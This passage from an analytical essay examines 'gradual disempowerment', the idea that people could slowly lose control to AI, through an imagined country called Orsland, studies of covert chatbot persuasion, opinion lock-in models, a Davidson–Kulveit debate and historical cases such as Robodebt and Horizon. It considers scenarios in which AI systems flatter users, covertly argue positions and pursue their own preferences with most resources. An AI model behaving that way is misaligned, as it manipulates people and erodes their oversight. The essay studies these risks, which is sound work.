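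But these effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months.

Persuasion also requires people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Other users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved them by 0.36 standard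 deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to mention basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never saw a mention. A company that wants to change many minds through a chatbot may therefore have to do it openly, where journalists and regulators can see it.

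That is more reassuring about present-day chatbots than about Orsland in year 9, where AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Such systems wouldn't have to wait for a reader to bring up a subject, and they could repeat a message often enough to make up for its fading effect. Neither experiment tested this. Influence could also come from more than one side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, but that the companies supplying the AI could decide which positions it will argue for.

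### Why going back gets harder

People who have no leverage over an institution might still be able to replace it and do the work themselves, but this tends to get harder the longer they wait.

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how one technology can drive out another. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful with every person who adopts it. Someone who prefers A will still choose B if

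r(n_B − n_A) > d,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, r is the benefit from each extra user and d is how much this person prefers A. If d is 10 and r is 0.5, B needs a lead of more than 20 users. Sooner or later, chance gives one technology a big enough lead, and everybody chooses it from then on. It doesn't have to be the better one.

Automated offices could benefit from the same kind of increasing returns. As more of Orsland's ministries and companies use AI agents, suppliers design their systems for agents, and colleges stop training clerks. A ministry that still employs people then becomes harder to run.

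The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to such effects. A company with a bad system may lose customers to a competitor, but citizens can't take their benefits claims to another ministry. It is often hard to tell which policy caused a bad result. Politicians may leave office before a slow reform pays off, and people who already hold power can rewrite the rules to keep it.

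Increasing returns make an arrangement hard to leave, but not impossible. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to Arthur's account, arguing that if a better arrangement is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can usually profit by organising the switch. Governments can organise one too. Sweden's did when it changed the side of the road people drove on, even though few things have stronger increasing returns than driving on the same side as everyone else. But every Swedish driver still knew how to drive, and Orsland's minister has no comparable advantage.

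Skills may fade quickly when AI takes over part of a job. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

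That is a fall of about a fifth, in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. Lost skill may not explain all of it. The study didn't assign patients at random, and the doctors may have been more tired, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors could regain lost skill with practice. If they could, a hospital might easily preserve the skill by keeping some examinations free of AI. Orsland's ministry has a worse problem, because it has no experienced officials left to teach new ones.

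People would also need independent judgement to notice that something had gone wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how they might lose it. For example, 100 people and one AI might all be trying to estimate a number such as the country's true crime rate. At each step, every person makes their own rough measurement, and the AI combines everyone's opinions and announces the result. People treat the announcement as new evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. The AI then learns from their revised opinions as if those were new too, so everyone keeps counting the same evidence again.

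Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. With N participants including the AI, one trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the number of people multiplied by the two weights is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the right answer, but if it is higher, the group settles on a wrong answer and becomes ever more certain of it. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and early errors die out. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4 and the early errors persist, because new measurements add to people's confidence at a steady rate while the recycled confidence grows exponentially.

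With a billion users, even tiny weights would push the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues reply that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows. The result also assumes that people keep trusting the AI. In this model, if they became suspicious and the product stayed below 1 from then on, the recycled confidence would fade and new measurements would bring their beliefs back to the truth.

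Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents played members of the public and consulted an AI authority that had learned from their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. That might be partly because language models are more agreeable than people.

Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of users' ideas, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates,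 but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false. The loop may exist, but nobody has yet shown that it is strong enough to trap people.

### Would a few people stay in charge?

Davidson accepts that many people could lose power, but he mainly objects that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave a few people with the power. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

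His economic argument is that if AI does all the work, people's wages disappear, but by default people still own the companies and receive the income. He also argues that competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, since an investor can let an AI manage her money without supervision and keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

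In principle, redistribution could greatly raise most people's share of income. Suppose wages have vanished in Orsland and the richest tenth of the population owns 85% of everything that earns income, and so receives 85% of national income without redistribution. If the government takes half of all income and shares it equally, the richest tenth receives 47.5% and everybody else 52.5%. Davidson also suggests giving people money to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on a new government payment each year.

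Jan Kulveit, the first author of the 2025 paper, replied in the comments on Davidson's post that shares and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, which is another case of the shifted burden. Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when it already protects everyone's property. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that somebody who loses her savings today can still go to work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer for people who live mainly on wages. It also suggests that spreading investments across several countries would help, since no single government could then take everything.

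Kulveit added that money can be in someone's name without being under their control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it, although medieval kings had a lot. A commenter objected that the monarchy did not lose its power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The objection weakens the monarchy as a precedent for a peaceful loss of control, but Kulveit's narrower point about money still holds.

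Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whether leaders would lose power. Davidson can't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose it if their AI systems did what they wanted. He argues that there are only a few dozen of them, that truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger, and that they could agree not to compete so hard that they all lost. Kulveit thinks Davidson misunderstands how large institutions work. He argues that the person nominally in charge of a state or company often serves it more than they direct it, and that an institution's AI would also serve the institution rather than its head. He says that giving the American president an AI that obeyed him or her personally would amount to a dictatorship, which both the public and the rest of the state would resist.

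Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit agrees that the convincing scenarios need misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want on careful reflection, but he thinks they don't if it means only that AI does what its developer wants and approves of. Davidson thinks they need misalignment even under the weaker definition, and would worry much more about AI systems that seek power.

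The answer depends heavily on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets its AI decide everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other waits for human approval and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the second company still makes up 39% of their combined size. If waiting for approval cuts its growth to 5%, it makes up only 9%. Davidson's investors could avoid this slowdown by letting AI act for them without approval, but only if they could rely on it to keep serving their interests, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee.

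Davidson thinks an in-between state, where AI is flawed but not seeking power, may not last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment while gradual replacement was under way. He also wrote the strongest opposing case he could, in which many rival companies sell AI that flatters its users, people come to think it's fine for AI to pursue its own preferences, and AI systems eventually use over 99% of resources for their own purposes. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks change on that scale is unlikely.

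Davidson's main objection would be little comfort to most Orslanders, because if the owners of a few dozen companies kept control, the other nine million people would still have lost it. The middling version of the outcome requires only that most people have little influence, and even the strong version allows for a ruling group of a few thousand. His argument is therefore more about who would end up in control, and what might prevent it, than about whether most people would lose their say.

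His point about timing is more hopeful. A slow loss of control gives people years to notice it, and they could use AI to help them respond. They would be much more likely to succeed if they acted while institutions still needed something from them.

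## Checking whether people would notice and push back in time

To act in time, people need leverage, but they also have to notice that they are losing influence, identify the cause correctly, organise, get a decision made and enforce it. Orslanders managed most of this. They elected a party that promised to put people back in charge, but the party couldn't take back the benefits system.

### Five stages of correction

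People usually notice a problem because something gets worse, but a gradual loss of influence may come with better services and higher incomes. Suppose officials in Orsland's tax office overruled 12% of the agents' decisions in year 2 and only 0.5% in year 8. Either the agents improved or the officials stopped reading the files. An auditor could find out which by slipping in some deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many the officials catch. AI makes audits like this cheap, but it also makes problems harder to notice when agents write the reports that people use to judge them.

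In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson describes how people could notice the problem without an auditor: those who let AI content take over their lives will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes their idea of flourishing. Another, more hopeful commenter suggested that the French court read Voltaire partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty, and that AI would end that kind of shortage. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, theirs might be about as engaging as everyone else's. That would help only if the companies that run the platforms let people see it.

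People who notice a loss may still blame the wrong thing. A company that lays off half its staff may cite AI when the real reason is a bad investment. Jedlička says the true cause of lay-offs matters less than whom the public blames. Misplaced blame could cause a backlash against AI before the facts justify one, or turn the backlash on the wrong target. If Orslanders blame foreign competitors for falling wages, they may vote for tariffs, and the companies protected by the tariffs could go on automating. AI could help people trace how a decision was made, but a persuasive chatbot could just as easily tell each group of voters that the culprit is whoever they prefer to blame.

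Organising runs into the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965. If restoring human control over benefits were worth $500 to each of Orsland's nine million people, it would be worth $4.5 billion in all. Someone who campaigned for 100 hours would get $500 if the campaign succeeded, but so would everyone who stayed at home. Forty companies that stood to lose $50 million each would have less than half as much at stake in total, but each could afford a lobbyist. AI could make campaigning much less work by finding people with the same complaint and drafting their legal papers. It could also help police identify organisers or help a company fake a crowd of supporters.

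If a law takes four years to pass and companies replace their systems every six months, the law will be eight generations of software out of date when it passes. AI could draft the bill in a day, but it can't speed up the bargaining between coalition partners.

To enforce the decision, a government must be able to check compliance, impose a penalty that hurts the supplier, and keep the service running in the meantime. AI inspectors could check every transaction, while human inspectors might check one in a thousand. This would help as long as the AI inspectors didn't share the faults of the systems they inspected. But it wouldn't help a government that can't run the service itself, because switching the system off would hurt the government more than the supplier.

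If each of the five stages had an 80% chance of working, a single attempt would succeed about 33% of the time. People can try again, and three independent attempts would give them about a 70% chance of at least one success. But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because a ministry that lacked trained staff for the first attempt would probably still lack them for the second.

### Jedlička's critique

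Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out most of the process by which people notice and push back. He concentrates on Kasirzadeh's scenario and the 2025 paper, and criticizes both for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts to it. In his reading, both extend current trends, assume that people's attitudes won't change, and have AI spread through a fairly uniform world, where feedback only makes things worse and the public does nothing. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose whether to walk through.

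The charge of passivity is slightly too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but they deal with it briefly by assuming AI would help security forces contain it. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition gives that assumption some support, though it shows only a reduction in protests. Jedlička is right that a forecast needs to say more about resistance, and he describes several social mechanisms that could produce it.

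**Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could lead to strikes and new laws before many jobs are lost. But people who think AI control is inevitable have little reason to resist it.

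**Mobilisation.** Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs. "AI-loyalists" would be people whose living depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost work or independence because of it. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the Luddites because many are highly skilled professionals, and he cites the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. He admits that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. His loyalists are also a reason to expect pushback to fail. In Orsland, where automated companies fund everyone's monthly payment, even people who dislike AI have some reason to protect it.

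**Differences between regimes.** The European Union has strict AI rules and strong protections for workers, China's Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. If each of the ten largest economies had an independent 30% chance of keeping its people in charge, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%. The true figure would be lower because these countries compete with one another and many depend on the same few AI developers. Even so, the differences between them make the strong version of the outcome, which requires failure everywhere, much less likely, while having little effect on the likelihood of the weak version, which requires failure in only one democracy. Strict control of AI also does not always mean control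 by the public, since a ruling party could restrict AI mainly to protect itself.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom become motivated to get it back, a response he called reactance. An AI system that supervises people or tells them how to live could provoke it. But close contact can also make people attached to a machine. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak, and turned to them for security while their mothers were away. Reactance is also likely to be weaker when the loss is slow. For example, an Orslander who has never dealt with a human benefits officer may not feel that anybody has taken one away.

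Jedlička's main proposal is to separate two kinds of singularity. The technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as the arrival of AGI or of AI that rapidly improves itself. The "social singularity" is a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. It happens when their responses become powerful enough to change how AI develops or how governments and companies use it. If the social singularity came first, the prediction that people will lose control of AI could make itself false, because people who believed it would have stopped AI in time.

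Jedlička doesn't claim that it would turn out this way. People might ignore the warnings, or a government might crush the resistance and end up stronger, perhaps permanently. The idea is a useful reminder that people can respond to a danger before it arrives, but it is hard to use in a forecast. He doesn't specify how large a response has to be or how likely one is, and he says that his framework is not a complete predictive model.

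He also makes two concessions. Societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. Past escapes don't guarantee another when the technology is more intelligent than the people using it. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently even if they and AI lived together peacefully. He objects to how smoothly the story unfolds but doesn't rule out its ending.

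Adding negative feedback changes the ending only if the feedback is strong enough. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence, and AI adoption takes away 2 points a year. Resistance wins back up to a tenth of the lost points each year, but it weakens as people lose influence, because resisting takes influence too. When people have lost L points, resistance restores

0.1 × L × (1 − L/100)

points a year. The loss then levels off at about 28 points, where resistance restores as much as adoption takes. But if adoption takes 3 points a year, people eventually lose everything, because resistance never restores more than 2.5. Even at 2 points a year, a shock that pushed the loss past about 72 points would leave resistance too weak to recover.

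The numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in the model. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this and reply that AI weakens resistance too. The outcome then depends on how fast people lose influence compared with how fast they can win it back, and nobody has measured either rate.

### How resistance can start suddenly

Two theories that Jedlička cites in passing explain why a quiet public is poor evidence that people will stay quiet. In the first, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

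Suppose ten clerks in Orsland's benefits ministry will each walk out once a certain number of colleagues have done so, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The clerk with a threshold of 0 walks out first, then the clerk with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have left. Now suppose a second group has the same thresholds, except that the 1 is replaced by a 2. The first clerk walks out and nobody follows. The average threshold is only slightly higher, 4.6 instead of 4.5, but an observer would probably conclude that the first group was furious and the second was content.

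In a larger population, let F(x) be the share of people who would join once a share x was protesting. A protest that starts from nothing grows until it reaches the first point where F(x) = x. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points, the protest stops at about 6% of the population. If the standard deviation is 12.3 points, nearly everyone joins. The average is the same in both cases, so a poll of average attitudes could not show which outcome to expect.

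The model also shows why surveillance can be effective without frightening everybody. If facial recognition raises the first clerk's threshold from 0 to 1, nobody walks out. An app could help the clerks by collecting promises to walk out if all the others do, and keeping them secret until everyone had signed. No clerk would have to go first. Each would walk out with nine others, and since no threshold is above 9, all ten would be willing to sign.

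The economist Timur Kuran published the second theory in 1989. He argued that people often conceal what they want when they expect to be punished for saying it. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the punishment for speaking out, and the punishment becomes less likely as more people speak. A government that most people dislike can therefore look secure for decades. When a few people speak out, others learn that people share their views, and the opposition can grow so fast that it surprises even its leaders.

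Kuran's theory applies best to dictatorships, and perhaps to employees who worry about their careers. It explains less about democracies, where people can complain about AI at little risk, and many do. AI could also change who is surprised by opposition, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't say in public. A government with access to those conversations might learn how many people opposed it before those people knew it themselves. It could then offer concessions or arrest the likely leaders.

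Neither theory predicts that resistance will succeed. They can also mislead anyone who assumes that people in every quiet country are ready to revolt, since some countries are quiet because people are content.

### Would AI advisers help people to act?

Many people who doubt the gradual scenario expect AI to help prevent it. Before handing a ministry over to AI, a leader could ask a capable AI adviser what would happen next. If the forecast was that she would have no real power in ten years, she would choose another arrangement to keep her power, even if she didn't care about the public. Shareholders and board members have the same motive. This argument is strong if the advice is honest, somebody asks for it, and one person acting alone can avoid the danger.

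The last condition often fails. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to let AI run their armed forces without human approval. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both go ahead, each gets 1. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single year, going ahead is better for each country whatever the other does. An honest adviser that cared only about its own country would recommend going ahead, and both countries would end up with 1 instead of 3. Better advice doesn't help, because both leaders already understand the problem.

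Davidson replies that the leading states and companies would probably face such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier. Each country can threaten to go ahead in every later year if the other cheats once. Let δ be the chance, after each year, that there will be another round. Holding back is then worthwhile if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. The left side is the total a country can expect from holding back, and the right side is what it can expect from cheating now and getting 1 in every later round. So two countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have good reason to cooperate. But if a single year's lead could settle the contest permanently, there might be no later round in which to punish the cheat. The danger of lock-in therefore weakens one of the best reasons to expect cooperation.

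Davidson lists other obstacles when arguing against his own view. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners might have to agree, and democratic checks and balances would slow them down. They might refuse to deal with people whose ideology they despised. They might also have little selfish motive to act, since losing control wouldn't kill them.

Verification could be harder still. Before trusting a treaty, one country might have to let its AI inspect all the data and code behind the other's AI for anything hidden. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first country and would not have been inspected itself. Davidson nevertheless guesses that coordination wouldn't be too hard, partly because AI could help with the negotiations. His guess is more convincing for an agreement between two governments than for one that also has to bind hundreds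 of companies.

Competition can also put those who hold back at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies are racing to build the same system. Either is equally likely to be ahead, and any lead up to three months is equally likely. One company spends a month making sure that its system will leave people in charge. It now needs a lead of more than a month, so its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the extra work succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with a system that leaves people in charge is 1/6.

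That is a large sacrifice, but the company might have to make it only once. If caution reduces people's influence by a tenth once, they keep 90% of it, but if they lose a tenth of what remains with each of 20 generations of AI, they keep about 12%. Optimists expect something close to a single loss, since a loyal system could build loyal successors. Pessimists answer that even if a new system was loyal, checking this could remain expensive, and rivals who skipped the check would pull ahead each time.

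Careful people could try to keep up by letting AI invest for them, but Davidson points out that they might own less than 1% of the world's wealth. The majority could also outvote them on questions decided by vote.

Honest advice might also be hard to find. In Davidson's opposing case, AI companies stop offering truthful answers on subjects that make them look bad, and governments choose systems that justify what they already want to do. He doubts this would go far, since AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful systems for their own use. But users can't check a forecast that people will lose control in 30 years.

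Even a truthful adviser can answer only the questions people ask. In Orsland's first year, officials wanted to know how to catch more fraud, and nobody had a reason to ask whether the ministry would still be able to run itself in year 14. An adviser could raise the subject unprompted, but officials with a target to meet might find this irritating and ask the supplier to turn that feature off.

Kulveit's point that an institution's AI would serve the institution rather than its head also applies to AI advisers. An adviser loyal to the finance ministry might help the ministry grow without telling the minister that her own influence was declining. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit adds that weaker AI will already have changed companies and governments by the time they build superhuman advisers. For everyone to have a loyal adviser, a great deal of power would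 first have to move from institutions to individuals.

This is a good reply to the claim that future AI will simply fix the problem, but it doesn't show that useful advice will be unavailable. Ordinary people can already ask a commercial chatbot what might go wrong with a government's plans, and the chatbot doesn't have to be perfectly loyal to them to give a useful warning.

### Why people might look away

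Kulveit also describes how researchers reacted during about a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment. One reaction, which he calls a shell game, was to answer each worry about the economy, the state or culture by appealing to one of the other two. Each answer is reasonable alone, but it depends on a system that AI is also weakening.

In another pattern, which Kulveit calls a flinch, a researcher would follow the economic argument, then turn to a detail such as whether machines will give better massages, and never consider what the argument meant for the state. Others treated the idea as a familiar one under a new name. Kulveit suspects incentives play a part. AI companies built their plans around technical dangers and power struggles, so their employees gain little by asking what happens if everything works as intended. In early 2025 he thought probably fewer than ten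 economists were taking the problem seriously.

If experts look away, the public may be slow to notice the problem or find its cause. But this is only Kulveit's account of people who disagreed with him, and critics who are simply unconvinced can seem to be avoiding the problem. He admits that he doesn't know what is going on. One person who commented on his post did recognise the impulse to look away, and said it was tempting to dismiss the problem because technical alignment offered clearer work to do. Attention has grown since then, and by October 2026 the subject had appeared on a television network's news site, which suggests that at least some people can overcome that impulse.

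A more pessimistic view is that people's judgement had weakened before they began to rely on AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, is about conditions that would let dependence on AI take root "faster, deeper, and more irreversibly". If people have become worse at reading long arguments or checking what they are told, they would be worse at noticing a loss of influence and more tempted to let AI think for them.

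There is some evidence that political judgement is declining. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, average literacy had risen over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or fallen in the other countries with comparable data. But literacy is only a rough measure of political judgement, and ageing and migration also affect the averages. Weaker judgement would make people less likely to diagnose the problem correctly, but it wouldn't necessarily make them passive. Societies with far lower literacy than today's have organised unions and overthrown governments.

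### What has to be true for pushback to fail

Pushback fails if any one of its five stages stays blocked. Noticing seems the least likely to stay blocked when the process is slow. Enforcement is more likely to fail. Everyone may agree on the problem and still be unable to fix it if nobody can run the services without AI and the companies supplying the AI can ignore a strike.

Pushback also has to keep failing over repeated attempts. A protest that changes nothing can still train organisers and show other people how many agree with them, which makes the next protest easier. Something has to offset these gains. The government might arrest the organisers after each protest, or the ministries might lose more of their remaining experts between attempts. The government could also buy off the resistance. If Orslanders protest and receive a larger monthly payment, many may go home satisfied, although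 they have no more say over the budget than before.

For the middling and strong versions, this has to happen in many countries, including some that begin with strong unions, independent courts and a public that distrusts AI. These versions also require that keeping people in charge puts a country at a real disadvantage. If the disadvantage were small, or human oversight prevented enough expensive mistakes to outweigh it, other countries would have a selfish reason to copy that oversight, and competition would help people stay in control.

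Finally, people have to miss the period when correction is still fairly easy. Orsland's voters demanded human officials in year 14, after the last people who understood the benefits system had left. If they had demanded them in year 5, the minister could probably have found enough experienced staff.

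## Comparing the scenario with past cases of correction and failure to correct

Past cases offer some evidence about whether a country like Orsland would act in year 5 or wait until year 14. Governments and voters have often had to undo a harmful system after coming to depend on it. They sometimes succeeded within a few years, but in other cases they never did.

### Choosing the cases

It is easy to pick past cases that suit a conclusion, such as the ozone layer for an optimist or fossil fuels for a pessimist. To avoid this, researchers have to decide what kind of case to include, and what counts as correction, before looking at the outcomes. They then include every case that fits, preferably from a list that someone else compiled for another purpose.

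Scandals are a poor basis for estimating how often failures are corrected, because they include only the failures that somebody noticed. Suppose 20 governments run faulty automated systems, journalists expose five of them, and four of those five fix the fault while the 15 unexposed governments do not. The correction rate would be 80% among the exposed cases but only 20% overall. Scandals are still useful for finding out how long correction takes and who brings it about.

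It also helps to record the same facts about each case: the harm, how long it took outsiders to notice, how long it then took to stop the practice, who forced the change, and what people never got back. Outsiders count as having noticed once the public could read about the problem, which is usually long after the victims knew.

### Automated systems that accused people

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest real parallel to Orsland's benefits system. The welfare department had long compared benefit recipients' declared income with tax records, and its staff checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. Under Robodebt, software spread a person's earnings for a whole period evenly over its fortnights and treated the result as proof of a debt unless the person disproved it.

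Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have been earning while she claimed benefits. She then has to find payslips from up to five years ago. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people like her online.

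A royal commission later investigated. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes how the department launched the full scheme in September 2016 and was soon sending out 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the press was full of stories about false debts. The government nevertheless went on using averages as proof until November 2019, although several people and bodies could have stopped it:

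- In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not fit the law.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but department staff had a good deal of input into his report, which concluded that the debts were accurate. Ministers then cited it against their critics.
- Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average proved nothing. The department complied in each case and ignored the reasoning, which was easier because nobody published the decisions.
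- In 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

Two benefit recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Their cases led the government to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. The public had noticed the problem within about three months, but stopping the practice took almost three more years, so the difficulty lay in the stages of correction after noticing.

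*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimated that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded $746 million. Reuters (2025) reports that repayments and compensation have reached A$2.4 billion, and that the inquiry found the scheme had caused multiple suicides. Services Australia expects to start individually assessed payments in mid-2028, almost twelve years after the scheme's launch (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them.

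In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff should check, and Amnesty International later reported that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The way the law was interpreted also contributed to the problem, because a small error could oblige a family to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

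The National Ombudsman had criticised the tax office in 2017 for stopping the payments of several hundred families. Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer continued to pursue the matter. In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. By then, many parents had lost their homes or marriages, and the authorities had taken more than a thousand of their children into care, though not always because of the debts.

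Correction took longest in Britain. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services, in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters who ran branches had no access to that evidence.

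*Computer Weekly* published the first detailed account in 2009. The Post Office stopped these prosecutions by about 2015, but the convictions stood. In 2019, 555 claimants won in the High Court, helped by a former Fujitsu engineer's testimony that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and after a television drama caused a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in 2024 quashing hundreds more. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

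The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, and an attempt to replace it had run years late and far over budget. This detail is the most relevant to the weak version of the outcome because it shows that an institution can correct a system's worst harm and still be unable to do without the system. Robodebt was easier to end because the department could stop raising debts that way.

### Technologies that people held back

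Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had been on the market for about 45 years when two chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and had ended nearly all CFC production by 2010. The ozone above Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

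Leaded petrol was sold for much longer. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, a year after the fuel went on sale. The industry then paid for much of the research on the fuel's safety, and the United States didn't begin a serious phase-out until the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the fuel had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points each on average.

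Governments acted on human cloning before anyone was hurt. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has produced a verified human clone since, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people wanted a cloned child, and no country would have fallen behind by banning it. One scientist, He Jiankui, broke a similar taboo in 2018 by creating babies with edited genes.

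Fossil fuel use is the obvious example of a failure to correct. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and almost every government signed a climate treaty in or soon after 1992. Yearly fossil fuel emissions are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments have slowed the growth in emissions, and solar power has become cheap, but these changes count as correction only if emissions fall.

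Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has collected cases of what the group calls resisted technological temptations, technologies that people have held back from even though somebody stood to gain. The examples in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) include nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives and human cloning. In another example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

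The list is good evidence against the view that societies always build whatever is profitable. It can't show how often they resist such temptations, because it leaves out the ones they gave in to. Holding a technology back also isn't always a correction. The ban in the vaccine example may itself have been a mistake, and it took three decades to undo.

CFCs differ from fossil fuels mostly in the cost of giving them up. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Nearly everyone burned fossil fuels, and a country that stopped early bore costs that its rivals didn't. Delegating work to AI is like burning fossil fuels in this respect, because millions of firms each gain from it. The supply of the most advanced AI chips is more like that of CFCs, since only a handful of companies can make them. Regulators who wanted to slow this delegation would therefore find it easier to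 regulate the chip makers than the users.

### Breaking the machines

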